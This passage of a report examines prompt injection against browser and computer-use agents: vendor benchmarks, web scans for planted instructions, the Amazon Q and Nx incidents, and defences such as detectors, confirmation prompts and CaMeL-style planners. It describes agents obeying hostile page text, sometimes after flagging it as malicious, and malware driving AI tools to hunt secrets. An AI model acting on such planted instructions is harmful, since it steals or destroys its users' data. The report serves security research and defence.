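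If anything, the conditions favoured the other companies, because Anthropic's models ran without extra safeguards while the others ran as public services, which may include some. The gap of eight to ten times between Opus 5 and the best models from Meta and OpenAI is too large to dismiss as noise, but the benchmark pools three settings, so the gap could differ for computer use alone. Google's position is also unclear, because Anthropic warns against comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro with the rest. Competitors wrote some of the attacks with that model as their target.

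In this comparison, the results for Google's and Meta's models and the rates for GPT-5.6 come only from a rival's document. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, is "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT‑5.6 Sol", but it gives no rate and leaves the details to the full system card. The claim is believable, since Opus 5 shows how much a model can improve in one generation. But Astra could be far more robust than Sol and still fail several times as often as Opus 5, so the claim doesn't establish how Astra compares with other developers' models.

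By September, Gray Swan had enlarged the benchmark to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Anthropic calls Fable 5.1 its most robust model yet on this version. Rates from the two versions are not directly comparable. The ranking can also depend on whose models participants could attack when they wrote their entries, because models tend to do worse on attacks from competitions they were part of.

### The case that browser injection is nearly solved

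In July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* suggested that Anthropic might have solved the main security problem of browser agents. It based this on the last browser row of the first table, where no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. The article contrasts this result with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

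The evidence is stronger than the headline suggests. Professional red-teamers (people paid to attack a system to test it) wrote the attacks for complex web pages. Without safeguards, these attacks succeeded in nearly a third of attempts against Opus 4.8, a model then only two months old. Anthropic kept the scenarios out of its training data and chose ones in which the agent always sees the hostile text, which it would often miss in ordinary use.

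The zero is in line with results across the models Anthropic tested with auto mode on. It tested four models, three of them both with and without reasoning, and two of about 9,000 attempts succeeded, both against Opus 4.8. For Opus 4.8 with reasoning, auto mode cut the number of successes from about 400 to one on the same attacks.

An attacker would have to fool the model, a program that inspects its inputs and another that inspects its outputs, so improvements in the model and the safeguards should roughly multiply. Without the safeguards, about 48 of 1,290 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. If auto mode stopped the same share of these successful attempts as it did for Opus 4.8, about one attempt in 11,000 would get through.

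### What the zero leaves open

Most of this argument depends on the attacks staying the same. According to the May card, the red-teamers developed them against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then replayed them on other models. The identical scores for Opus 4.8 show that the July test used the same set. Anthropic lists that test among those against adaptive attackers, but the red-teamers adapted their attacks to Opus 4.7, which is two versions older than Opus 5. Neither card describes anyone revising an attack against auto mode.

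In the previous browser test, the attack success rate had also fallen close to zero with Opus 4.8, so Anthropic commissioned new attacks. These succeeded in 62.8% of scenarios against the unprotected model and 3.9% with safeguards on, which is a good sign for auto mode. But safeguards were also on when the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 rose from 0% to 64.3% in the screen test. Attackers can adapt to safeguards as well as to the model, as Zenity's researchers did when they rewrote a page until it got past all the classifiers in OpenAI's Atlas browser.

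Anthropic replies that its tests are harsher than real conditions, because real attackers don't know the system they are attacking and repeated attempts increase their risk of detection. This is true of attackers who experiment on the victim, but not of those who practise on their own copy of the product, as Zenity did with Comet.

The zero result also applies only to the configuration with auto mode. Without auto mode or any other safeguard, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 11 scenarios with reasoning on and 15 with it off. Developers who build their own browser agent on the model start without those safeguards. Users of Claude Cowork, the Anthropic product in which the test ran, always have the program that checks incoming text, but they may not have auto mode. Anthropic didn't include that configuration in the browser test, so the rate for those users is somewhere between the two published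 ones. *Harness Matters* found large differences between harnesses running the same models, which is another reason not to apply the result to other products.

Anthropic designed and ran this test, and has a commercial interest in the outcome. There is little sign that it manipulated the results, since the same tables show Mythos 5 doing badly and Sonnet 5 beating the model Anthropic was launching. The choice of scenarios is a bigger concern, because outsiders can't inspect them. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of all those browser agents encounter, zero failures would be compatible with the agent failing in about 2% of all scenarios.

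Outside tests report higher rates, but they are weaker evidence against the claim than they look. Wu and colleagues found 36% for Opus 4.5 on browser tasks, compared with the 8.0% Anthropic reported for the unprotected model, but their figure doesn't measure injection alone, for the reasons given earlier. SIR's 24% against Opus 4.8 comes from a desktop agent and doesn't contradict Anthropic, whose own screen test found that attacks succeeded against the same model in half of the scenarios within 200 attempts. None of these studies tested Opus 5 or auto mode.

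The cards therefore support only the claim that attacks of the kind skilled people were writing in early 2026 now almost never work against Claude in a browser with auto mode on. Only a fresh attempt can show whether the same people could write new attacks that work. Anthropic ran one for Opus 4.8, a week-long contest with cash prizes in which experts attacked models whose names were hidden. It covered four browser scenarios and left out the protections that Claude's products add. When Opus 5 came out, Anthropic was still setting up the next contest. A contest that let people attack the finished product, with auto mode on, would test the reported zero much better than another replay of the old attacks.

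## Is anyone attacking these agents outside the laboratory?

Researchers or paid testers carried out nearly all of the attacks described so far. Evidence about real attackers is harder to interpret, because reports of attacks "in the wild" often run together four different claims:

- Hostile instructions exist online.
- Agents in ordinary use read them.
- Some of those agents obey.
- Someone suffers harm as a result.

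Public evidence of attacks outside the laboratory gets scarcer at each step from planting hostile instructions to harming a victim. A scan of the web can show that such instructions exist. Showing that an agent read them usually requires data from the company that runs it, since outsiders can't see which pages it opens. Showing that the agent obeyed requires a record of its actions, and showing harm requires tracing a victim's loss back to those actions.

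### What is on the public web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) in the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of known injections, then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials, news articles and other pages that only discuss such attacks. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million.

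Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected servers, added 3,312 injections, for a total of 15,387. These additions don't help to estimate how common injections are, because the researchers searched both services only for pages that matched their phrases. They may also make the problem look more widespread than it is. Of the 2,042 hosts in the combined collection, 1,018 use the same template, so a single operator or piece of software could account for about half of them.

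In the Common Crawl pages, site operators placed 80.6% of the injections on their own sites. Another 17.6% were in material that other people supplied to a platform, such as job advertisements. Only 220 injections (1.8%) were in comments and other user posts, although many of the attacks in earlier sections depend on that kind of text.

Khodayari and colleagues also worked out what each injection in the combined collection seemed to be for:

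| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by asking for meaningless output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the AI's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source, review or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain secrets or the developer's instructions | 13 | 10 |

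Some injections have more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than 15,387. Many people who wrote these injections would probably not call themselves attackers. An employer may plant an instruction in an application form to catch applicants who let an AI fill it in, and a site owner who asks for random numbers may want to spoil the data of companies that copy the site.

The disruption row includes 157 injections, on 24 hosts, meant to make the AI carry out a destructive command, such as deleting a database. These and the 13 attempts to obtain secrets are the closest to the hijacks that researchers have demonstrated, and together they make up about 1% of the collection.

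### How much of it an agent would see

Khodayari and colleagues classify 87% of the injections as hidden from people. About 70% are in places a browser never displays, such as comments in a page's code or the headers a server sends with the page. Most of the rest are in the page itself, concealed by tiny letters, matching colours or overlapping elements. The researchers may have counted slightly too many of these, because they treat text as hidden if its contrast falls below a common accessibility standard, even though people can often still read it.

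Text hidden from people may also be hidden from a computer-use agent. An agent that works from screenshots can't see headers or code comments, and the accessibility tree normally omits them too. Much of this collection therefore seems to target programs that download a page and pass its raw contents to a model. When the researchers opened the affected pages in January 2026, they found only 236 injections visible to a person.

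Injections often stay online for a long time. Two-thirds of the pages for which the researchers found a copy from a year earlier already contained an injection then. But about a third of the injections in the ordinary body of a page had disappeared by January, three months after the Common Crawl snapshot. Some disappeared because a job advertisement had expired or a form had changed.

The search could find only text that resembled a phrase on the list. It would probably miss injections disguised as part of the user's task, such as Zenity's calendar invitations. It would also miss instructions in images, in many languages other than English, on pages that require a login, and on sites that show the injection only to AI visitors. The counts are therefore minimums. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections openly tell the model to abandon its task, but many of the phrases they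 searched for do the same, so the search favored injections of that kind.

### Do models obey what is already out there?

To test this, Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different injections, each with the page it came from, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. The models followed the injection in 81 of them, or 1.6%.

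The highest compliance rate for any group of models was 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text. That figure is an average over three models, so one of them may have complied more often. Converting a page to plain text removes the signs that a passage was hidden, so the injection looks like ordinary content. When the models received a structured description of the displayed page, which is the closest of the four formats to what many browser agents read, they complied in 1.1% of trials. The rate was 0.2% when they received the server's complete response, but about a quarter of those trials ended in an error, mostly because the text was too long for the model, and these failures aren't evidence of resistance.

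In six trials, a model pointed out the malicious instruction and obeyed it anyway.

Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that summarising a page is a poor substitute for operating a computer. The models had no mouse or command line, so the trials can't show whether any of them would have deleted a file. An agent might do worse because it reads many pages during a long task and can fail on any of them, or it might do better because a model may be more cautious about running a command than about changing the style of a summary.

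### What security companies have found

In April 2026, Google published a study of how much malicious actors use these attacks on the public web. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the search covered two to three billion pages a month and focused on static websites, including blogs, forums and comment sections. According to SecurityWeek, Google searched Common Crawl for known phrases, then used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false matches. Google found pranks, attempts to influence search results or keep AI agents away, helpful guidance for AI systems, and some malicious attacks.

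A few of the malicious injections asked the AI to send out private files. But Google "did not observe significant amounts of advanced attacks", as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. It concluded that attackers had not yet used researchers' published methods on a large scale. This agrees with Khodayari and colleagues, but the confirmation is weaker than it seems because both teams searched the same archive for known phrases and would tend to miss the same attacks. Google also left out social media.

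Google also reported that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Khodayari and colleagues note that Google did not estimate how common such injections are. Without that estimate, it is hard to know how worrying the rise is, since the injections could still be very rare.

Some of the malicious pages are serious attempts to steal money. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns found by ThreatLabz, the research team at the security company Zscaler. One used fake software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers manipulated search results to rank their pages higher, so that agents would be more likely to find them on their own. In his demonstrations, by contrast, Rehberger had to send the agent to his hostile page himself.

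Another security company, Forcepoint, found ten injections in the wild. The attackers' goals included fraud, destroying data and stealing access keys. Forcepoint researcher Mayur Sewani says that the impact depends on the AI's privileges, and that a browser AI that can only summarise is low-risk (Infosecurity Magazine, *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*).

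Unit 42 describes its first observed case of an attacker using an injection to evade an AI system that reviews advertisements. The report appeared on 3 March 2026 and documents 22 techniques for building injections, according to VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*. The attacker targeted a real system and had a commercial reason to deceive it. However, an ad review system is not a computer-use agent and has no access to a user's accounts.

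These findings leave little doubt that some people are writing injections with criminal intent. However, a hostile page alone does not show whether any agent acted on it.

### What a working browser agent reads

Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, is in a much better position to know whether agents come across such pages. In October it released *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study it led. The study started from pages that a deployed browser agent, presumably Comet, had read between 1 September 2025 and 21 September 2026.

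The researchers examined only some of the pages the agent read: about 603,000 that the agent's own injection classifier had flagged, plus up to 3,000 a day that matched a list of suspicious text patterns. After removing duplicates, they had 1,092,957 pages. Three language models then judged each page twice, and the researchers kept a page if at least four of the six judgments were that it contained an instruction meant to redirect an agent. That left 58,036 pages, or 5.3%. The researchers call these injections "operative", a term that covers any text meant to redirect an agent, whether or not it worked.

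The 5.3% is a share of the pages that had already looked suspicious, not of all web pages or of all the pages the agent read. Calculating prevalence would require dividing by the total number of pages the agent read. If that total were two billion (an invented figure), 58,036 would be about 29 pages in a million.

The numerator is uncertain too. The pool left out injections that both the classifier and the text patterns missed, and the daily limit may have excluded others. Some of the 58,036 are also probably false alarms. GPT-5.5, one of the three judges, wrongly flagged about a fifth of the clean pages in the study's detection test. Requiring four votes should remove most such errors, but the pool was so large that if even 1% of its clean pages got four votes, that would add about 10,000 false alarms.

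Some of the collected pages that Comet read may also have been tests by security researchers rather than attacks by criminals. Researchers at Zenity, LayerX and elsewhere were attacking Comet during this period.

Even so, this is the best available evidence that agents in ordinary use encounter injections, and these injections look different from those in the web scans. Chen and colleagues' finished benchmark contains 38,675 injections, 32,187 from pages the agent read and the rest from an earlier benchmark. In total, 6,887 are meant to extract data, compared with 13 in Khodayari and colleagues' collection. Even if every injection from the earlier benchmark had that goal, about 400 of the 6,887 would still have come from pages a real agent read. Thousands of the injections also came from shared documents and several hundred from email, which public web scans rarely reach.

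Only about 11% of the benchmark's injections are the familiar type that tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions. This suggests that a search for well-known phrases misses many injections, although some of the others may contain those phrases too.

New kinds of attack keep appearing. The researchers describe each injection by its type, its position on the page and its goal, and the number of distinct combinations grew from 481 at the end of 2025 to 614 by September 2026. The number of injections collected each quarter rose and fell, but it depends partly on how many pages the researchers sampled, so it doesn't reliably show whether attacks are becoming more frequent.

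Perplexity has a commercial interest in this subject, since the paper also presents injection detectors that the company trained on the collection. Outsiders can't check how representative the pages are, because only Perplexity knows what else its agent read.

### Weak attacks that attackers could improve

The collection doesn't show what the agent did after reading the pages. The classifier that flagged many of these pages may also have stopped the agent from acting on them.

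Chen and colleagues replayed injections from the benchmark against seven models acting as agents, and the attacks succeeded on 0.5 to 4.0% of tasks. When the researchers adapted the injections to each model, the success rate rose to between 31 and 95%.

The low rates are similar to the 1.6% in Khodayari and colleagues' trials, and together they suggest that most injections online today are weak. But these injections seem to have been written with little effort, so the low rates are poor evidence that the agents are safe. The rates could rise quickly if attackers decided that hijacking agents was worth more work.

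Adapted attacks also succeeded much more often when the attacker only wanted to change what the agent told its user than when the agent had to alter data or settings. The success rates were 41% and 8% against Claude Sonnet 5, and 81% and 29% against GPT-5.5.

How often agents obey unmodified injections depends on what counts as obeying. The 0.5 to 4.0% range includes only attacks that achieved a specific goal, and Sonnet 5's rate was 2.1%. In a separate test, a language model judged whether the agent had followed the injection in its reply or its actions. By that measure, Sonnet 5 followed the injection on about 20% of pages, even though it had identified the same pages as attacks when asked to look for them.

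### Amazon's coding assistant

In July 2025, a hacker inserted malicious code into Amazon Q, a coding assistant for the VS Code editor, and Amazon sent the code to users in an official update. JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) explains that the code was meant to start Amazon's command-line agent and instruct it to wipe the user's computer and cloud resources.

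The hacker got in through an ordinary security mistake. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), an access token had more permissions than it needed, which let the hacker add code to the project's public repository. An automated process then included that code in version 1.84.0.

The code contained a syntax error and never ran. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says no customer's systems changed. It withdrew the version and replaced the token. The hacker told 404 Media that the aim was to expose Amazon's AI "security theater" (*Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*).

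No agent was hijacked in this case, and no user lost data. AWS had an interest in that conclusion, but it had published the extension's code, so others could check whether it would run. The incident is still alarming because, without one typing mistake, a trusted update could have delivered destructive instructions to agents on many developers' machines.

### The Nx packages

A month later, a similar attack did real damage. Nx is a set of tools for building software, with about six million installations a week. On 26 August 2025, attackers stole the token that Nx used to publish its packages and released malicious versions, which stayed online for four hours. According to Nx's own account, *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), when a developer installed one, a script searched the computer for sensitive data, tried to get AI tools such as Claude and Gemini to help, and uploaded the results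 to a public page in the developer's GitHub account.

*s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, found that the attack leaked secrets from more than 1,700 users. The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make public over 6,700 private code repositories from at least 480 accounts.

The AI tools contributed little to this harm. About half of the victims had at least one such tool installed. The malware started the tools with their permission checks turned off and prompted them to look for files that might contain secrets. Claude refused in almost a quarter of its runs, and almost a quarter of Gemini's runs failed because it could only search certain folders. In many other cases, the tool searched only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files. Wiz concludes that the AI step succeeded in under a quarter of cases. The roughly 20,000 files that Wiz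 recovered from this step contained fewer than 100 distinct working secrets, while the attack as a whole leaked more than 2,000. The conventional part of the malware took passwords and tokens directly.

The attackers rewrote their instruction at least twice during those few hours, so adaptive attackers exist outside the laboratory. They weren't very good at adapting, since one of the new versions made the models refuse more often.

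The Nx attack fits the literal definition of hijacking, but the attackers' program was already running on the computer. It gave the agents orders through the same channel as the user, so the attackers didn't have to plant text for an agent to find. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* therefore groups the Nx and Amazon Q attacks with other malware that calls an AI. Training a model to treat web pages as untrusted would not have stopped either attack. Claude's refusals helped because they were based on the request itself.

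### Why there are so few confirmed cases

The closest case to a confirmed hijack through planted text involved a hostile file in a customer's Downloads folder. OpenAI's Codex followed instructions in the file, but Forever Security's software blocked the installation, so no harm followed. The only account of the incident comes from Forever Security.

None of these incidents involves an agent that operated a screen or browser, followed instructions planted by a criminal, and caused its user a loss. If such attacks were common, more examples would probably be public by now. Security companies benefit from publicity and already announce planted instructions that may never have hijacked an agent, so they would be unlikely to withhold a real case unless the victim insisted.

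But a hijack can be hard to notice. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations affected by the Nx attack, and the vast majority did not know about it, even though their secrets had been on public pages. A hijacked browser agent would leave even less evidence, because it acts from the user's account and may still complete the task correctly.

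## What prevents a hijack, or limits the damage?

Developers can try to stop an agent from adopting an attacker's goal, or they can assume that it sometimes will and limit what it can do next. Training and detectors depend on a model detecting the attack, and confirmation requests depend on the user doing so. Restricting the agent's permissions and hiding untrusted content from the model that chooses its actions both work even if the attack goes undetected, but they also prevent the agent from doing some of the tasks people want it to do.

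### Training the model to ignore planted instructions

Developers train a model on examples in which a web page or email contains an instruction the user never gave. In SecAlign, a method that Seip and colleagues cite, each example comes with a safe reply and an unsafe one, and training makes the safe reply more likely. Other methods teach the model to prioritize instructions from its developer and user over anything in outside content.

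Training protects the agent in every product that uses the model, and it adds nothing to the cost of a task. The developers' tests described earlier suggest it has become quite effective. Seip and colleagues also ran ten of their hardest attacks through Anthropic's computer-use service with its default classifiers. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten attacks and completed all ten tasks, but ten attacks are too few to rule out a true success rate of about one in four for the attacker.

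Two of the ten succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5. Both times, the user had asked it to send a sales report to a colleague, and it sent the report to an impostor with a similar address. The attacker only had to supply the wrong recipient for an action the user wanted, so a model that ignores every planted instruction could still make this mistake.

Models can also follow injections that they are able to detect. Chen and colleagues tested fifteen models both as agents and as detectors on the same pages. In 74% of the cases where an agent followed an injection, the same model had flagged the page as an attack when asked to classify it. GPT-6 Astra both flagged and followed injections on 1.6% of pages, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so on 15.8%. The study counted even adopting a requested tone as following an injection, so these figures overstate the harm. Still, they are a good reason to have a separate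 program check pages.

### Detectors and their false alarms

A detector examines a page before the agent reads it and blocks the page if it seems to contain an injection. Chen and colleagues trained a small one, BrowseSafe-Guard, on pairs of pages that differ only in whether the injection is present. Let $s_a$ be the detector's score for the attacked page and $s_c$ its score for the clean copy. Training minimises

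$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ell(s_a,1)+\ell(s_c,0)\right]+\lambda\,\log\left(1+e^{\,m-(s_a-s_c)}\right)$$

The first part, $\ell$, penalises wrong labels, where the correct label is 1 for an attack and 0 for a clean page. The second part, weighted by $\lambda$, is large unless the attacked page scores higher than its copy by about $m$. Because both pages have the same topic and layout, the detector can't reduce this second penalty by learning, for example, that injections are common on forums.

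The study compares this detector with general-purpose models prompted to do the same job. The ranges cover three formats: the page's code, plain text and the accessibility tree. The study does not report the share of injections caught, but it can be calculated from the reported accuracy and false-alarm rate because half of the test pages contain an injection.

| Detector | Injections caught | Harmless pages flagged | False alarms per 200 harmless pages |
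|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 92–98% | 1.4–7.4% | 3–15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96–97% | 13.8–15.1% | 28–30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97–98% | 19.1–21.2% | 38–42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 77–80% | 3.8–4.8% | 8–10 |

Suppose a user's agent reads 200 pages a day and Astra checks them all. Astra would raise 28 to 30 false alarms. If each alarm blocks the page, the agent loses access to about a seventh of the pages it needs. If each alarm goes to the user, the user gets about 30 interruptions a day, almost all of them needless.

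How pointless depends on how common injections are. If a fraction $b$ of pages contain one, and the detector catches a fraction $t$ of these and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of the rest, then the chance that an alarm is genuine is

$$\frac{bt}{bt+(1-b)f}$$

If there were one injection in every 10,000 pages, only about one in 1,500 of Astra's alarms would be genuine. Khodayari and colleagues found a rate well below that on the public web.

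The real false-alarm rate may be lower, because the harmless pages in this test are cleaned copies of pages that carried injections and may look more suspicious than an average page. A developer can also reduce false alarms by making a detector less sensitive. With a stricter threshold, BrowseSafe-Guard flags only about two harmless pages in 200, but misses about a sixth of the injections in plain text and the accessibility tree.

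BrowseSafe-Guard also had an advantage because it was trained on pages made the same way as the test pages. Its low cost is a more dependable benefit. Checking 1,000 pages costs about $0.18, compared with $19 to $181 for the large models.

Chen and colleagues then let an adaptive attacker revise its injections against an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with and without the detector. The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with the original injections, but the attacker had still succeeded on 60% of tasks after eight attempts and 84% after 64. Without the detector, those rates were 79% and 94%. When there was no attack, the detector reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 97.9% to 91.2%.

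A detector is therefore useful against careless injections, which make up most of those online today, but it only slows down an attacker who can test attacks against it.

### Asking the user first

A harness can pause before an important action and ask the user to approve it. In Chrome, Google requires this approval for purchases and for access to banking and medical sites, according to *Google explains how Chrome secures agentic AI features with human oversight guardrails*. Approval protects the user even if neither the model nor a detector notices an attack.

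Approval requests offer less protection if people approve them without reading them, a problem Seip and colleagues call confirmation fatigue. They cite a 2009 article on security fatigue in general and give no data on people who supervise agents. The worry is still plausible. In Forever Security's test of Cursor, a single keypress was enough to approve the attacker's command, and none of the fifteen people who reviewed files for ReadSecBench identified the malicious instructions.

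The objection is much stronger against frequent approval requests than against rare ones. Someone who sees 30 requests a day and never finds a real attack learns to approve them by default. The same person has more reason to read a request that appears once a month and involves paying an unknown recipient. Developers should save approval requests for actions that are hard to undo.

Confirmation prompts should, where possible, take the recipient, amount or file name from the action itself rather than from the agent's description, because a hijacked agent may describe a harmful step as part of the task. In Zenity's Google Drive attack, the user approved a plan that looked reasonable.

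*What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) describes a browser agent, INTACT, that asks the user only about the riskiest steps. INTACT records who created or changed each element of a page and shows the model one element at a time. The model's proposed action can affect only that element, so the text of an advertisement can't cause a click on the site's own payment button. The harness asks the user before acting on third-party content.

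On 1,091 real web pages with added attacks, 12.8% of the attacks got past INTACT's planner, compared with 73.1% for a conventional planner. The attacks that got past INTACT's planner could at most trigger a request for the user's approval. A careless user could still approve them, so INTACT doesn't solve confirmation fatigue, but it gives the user far fewer chances to make that mistake. INTACT's restriction disrupted 3.7% of tasks.

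### What a virtual machine protects

A virtual machine has its own files, programs and settings. If a hijacked agent deletes everything in it, the user can discard it and start again from a saved copy. But the virtual machine separates the agent only from the user's real computer, so the agent can still access anything the user puts inside.

| What the attacker is after | If the agent runs in a virtual machine |
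|---|---|
| Files on the user's real computer | Protected, unless the user shares a folder with the virtual machine |
| Files inside the virtual machine | Exposed; a saved copy restores deleted files but does not undo a theft |
| Passwords, access keys and login cookies inside it | Exposed, and often usable from the attacker's own computer |
| Email, cloud storage and other online accounts | Exposed if the agent is logged in |
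| Other devices on the same network | Exposed, unless network settings block access |

Seip and colleagues ran all their tests in virtual machines, and attackers still hijacked their unprotected agent in up to 46% of the tasks in a test set. The attacks included deleting a bank statement and sending out private files. Others tried to leak environment variables, settings where developers often store access keys. The data was fake, but the virtual machines would not have protected real data stored in them from these attacks.

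The accounts and data a user puts in an agent's isolated environment matter more than the isolation itself. The agent can have its own email address instead of using the user's personal account. A developer can give it an access key that works for only one project and expires after an hour, and a network rule can limit which servers it contacts. With these limits, an attacker who hijacks the agent may gain very little. The drawback is that an agent without access to its user's email can't answer that email.

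### Limits in the browser's code

Perplexity fixed Zenity's calendar attack with a hard block, code that stops Comet's agent from opening local files regardless of the model's output. Researchers bypassed the block twice before it worked. Each time, they had found a gap in the code, which programmers can close. Text on a web page can't override the block when the code works correctly. The block also prevents users from having Comet work with local files when they want it to.

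Google took a broader approach with Chrome, which sorts the websites relevant to a task into those the agent may only read and those where it may also act (TechBriefly, *Google uses Gemini critic model to monitor Chrome agents*, 9 December 2025). This should keep an agent on a shopping task out of the user's email.

A second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, compares each proposed action with what the user asked for. It sees only information about the action, not the web page's content, so an attacker can't use the page to give it instructions directly. If the action doesn't fit the request, the critic can veto it and have the planner try again. Google Cloud describes the critic as partly inspired by CaMeL, a research design discussed below. Chrome also has an injection detector and the approval requests mentioned above. Google says the layers should make attacks "difficult and costly",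 which is a weaker claim than saying they prevent attacks.

An attack that stays on permitted sites and looks like part of the task could presumably pass both checks. Browsers can also misidentify the source of content. According to Iqbal, Chrome's agent ignores embedded frames from unrelated sites, but if an outside company's script writes text directly into the page, the browser treats that text as the site's own. On 1,270 real pages, the standard method wrongly attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site.

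In the study they presented in August 2026, Zenity's researchers hijacked Gemini in Chrome, though the versions they tested may have lacked some of these protections.

### A planner that never sees the screen

In 2023, Simon Willison proposed dividing an agent's work between two models. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted content, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. An injection can still make the quarantined model give a false answer, but can't make it do anything else.

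CaMeL applies this idea to agents that call software tools. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues adapt it to agents that operate a screen, in a system now often called CaMeL-CUA. It works as follows:

1. The planner receives the user's request and writes a complete program for the task before anything reads the screen. The program includes alternatives, in case a cookie notice appears or the browser is already open.
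2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. When the program needs something from the screen, such as the position of the search box, the interpreter asks the quarantined model.
4. Before acting, the program checks its assumptions, for instance whether the login page is open. A quarantined model answers yes or no.
5. The interpreter follows the branch that the planner wrote for that answer and carries out the click.

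The planner never receives any of the answers. A hostile page can influence which branch the interpreter takes, but it can't add a step to the plan. To cover the possible outcomes, the planner writes about 213 lines of code with 40 branches for an average task. Roughly half of each plan is alternatives that never run.

According to the abstract, the design retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld. That figure is for 109 tasks, apparently those an unprotected Claude agent could complete, and a task counted as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. On a single attempt, CaMeL-CUA completed 28%. It used about 1.9 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent.

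A fixed plan also doesn't protect the values that pass through it, which is why the false cookie notice described earlier works. Foerster and colleagues tried to catch such tricks by comparing the screenshot with the page's code and by using a second model as a check. Their two attacks, one using false notices and the other altered images, still succeeded.

### Covering only the untrusted parts

The low completion rate suggests that models struggle to use a computer when they have to plan without seeing the screen. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) proposes a compromise, untrusted content masking (UCM), in which the planner sees the page with a placeholder such as "user comment" or "advertisement" over each untrusted part. The planner can follow the layout and adjust its plan without reading anything an attacker wrote.

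The planner learns what is under a placeholder by asking a quarantined model. According to Seip and colleagues, the answer may be a number, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a list. If the task needs free text, the user has to approve it.

This protection depends on correct labels, which can come from the site's owner or from a model that examines the page's structure with the text removed. *Secure-CUA* (2026) describes a similar system in which people write the rules for each application by hand, which is slower but doesn't depend on a model's guesses. UCM shows the planner everything that nobody has labelled as untrusted, so a missing label exposes it to attack. Iqbal notes that one mislabelled element raised the attack success rate against UCM from 0% to 6%.

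When Seip and colleagues had models write UCM's labels, the labels missed 37 to 44% of the untrusted elements that could contain free text. SA-CUA avoids this problem because it hides everything unless a rule identifies it as trusted.

A model writes these rules in advance, from a copy of the accessibility tree that shows the length of each text but not its content. A final check reads the real text but can only delete rules. On 160 hand-labelled screens, the rules hid all 6,467 untrusted elements that could contain free text. They also hid 62 to 77% of the trusted elements, depending on the model.

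### One package name, from forum post to terminal

Hiding untrusted text is not enough when the agent needs information from it. Suppose a user asks SA-CUA to install the Python package that a forum thread recommends for printing coloured text in a terminal. The thread's answer is termcolor.

1. Before starting, a classifier checks that the request describes the package well enough to verify it later. It would return a request such as "follow the instructions on screen" to the user.
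2. The agent opens the thread. The planner sees the forum's menus, with the posts blacked out.
3. The planner asks the quarantined model for a package name. The quarantined model reads the post and answers "termcolor". The harness accepts the answer only because it has the form of a package name, so a paragraph of instructions would fail here.
4. The planner receives a variable whose value it can't see. It can't yet use the variable in a command.
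5. The planner lists up to five packages that it already knows do this job. Ordinary code checks whether the hidden value exactly matches one of them.
6. If it does, the harness reveals the name, and the planner types the installation command. If it doesn't, the name stays hidden, and the planner has to find another way or give up.

If an attacker has replaced termcolor with the name of a malicious package, that name passes the third step because it has the right form. It fails the fifth because the planner wrote its list without seeing the post. Seip and colleagues avoid asking another model whether the name looks right, since an attacker could choose a name to persuade that model.

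Checking that the package exists would not be enough either, since anyone can register a name in PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The check is enough for software in Ubuntu's own archive, because only trusted maintainers can add to it.

### How the designs performed

Seip and colleagues compared SA-CUA with CaMeL-CUA and an ordinary agent. The table gives their results with Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, as the planner. Each cell shows the share of tasks on which an attack succeeded in at least one of three runs, followed by the average share of tasks completed.

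| Test | Ordinary agent | CaMeL-CUA | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 tasks from WASP | 4.8% / 81.7% | 0% / 61.1% | 0% / 88.9% |
| 65 tasks from RedTeamCUA | 46.2% / 95.4% | 0% / 18.5% | 0% / 86.2% |
| 78 tasks with a false value, such as a wrong address | 43.6% / 53.4% | 0% / 18.8% | 0% / 50.9% |
| 36 OSWorld tasks, no attack | – / 58.3% | – / 8.3% | – / 30.6% |
| 99 web tasks from UCM's benchmark, no attack | – / 90.9% | – / 9.1% | – / 50.5% |

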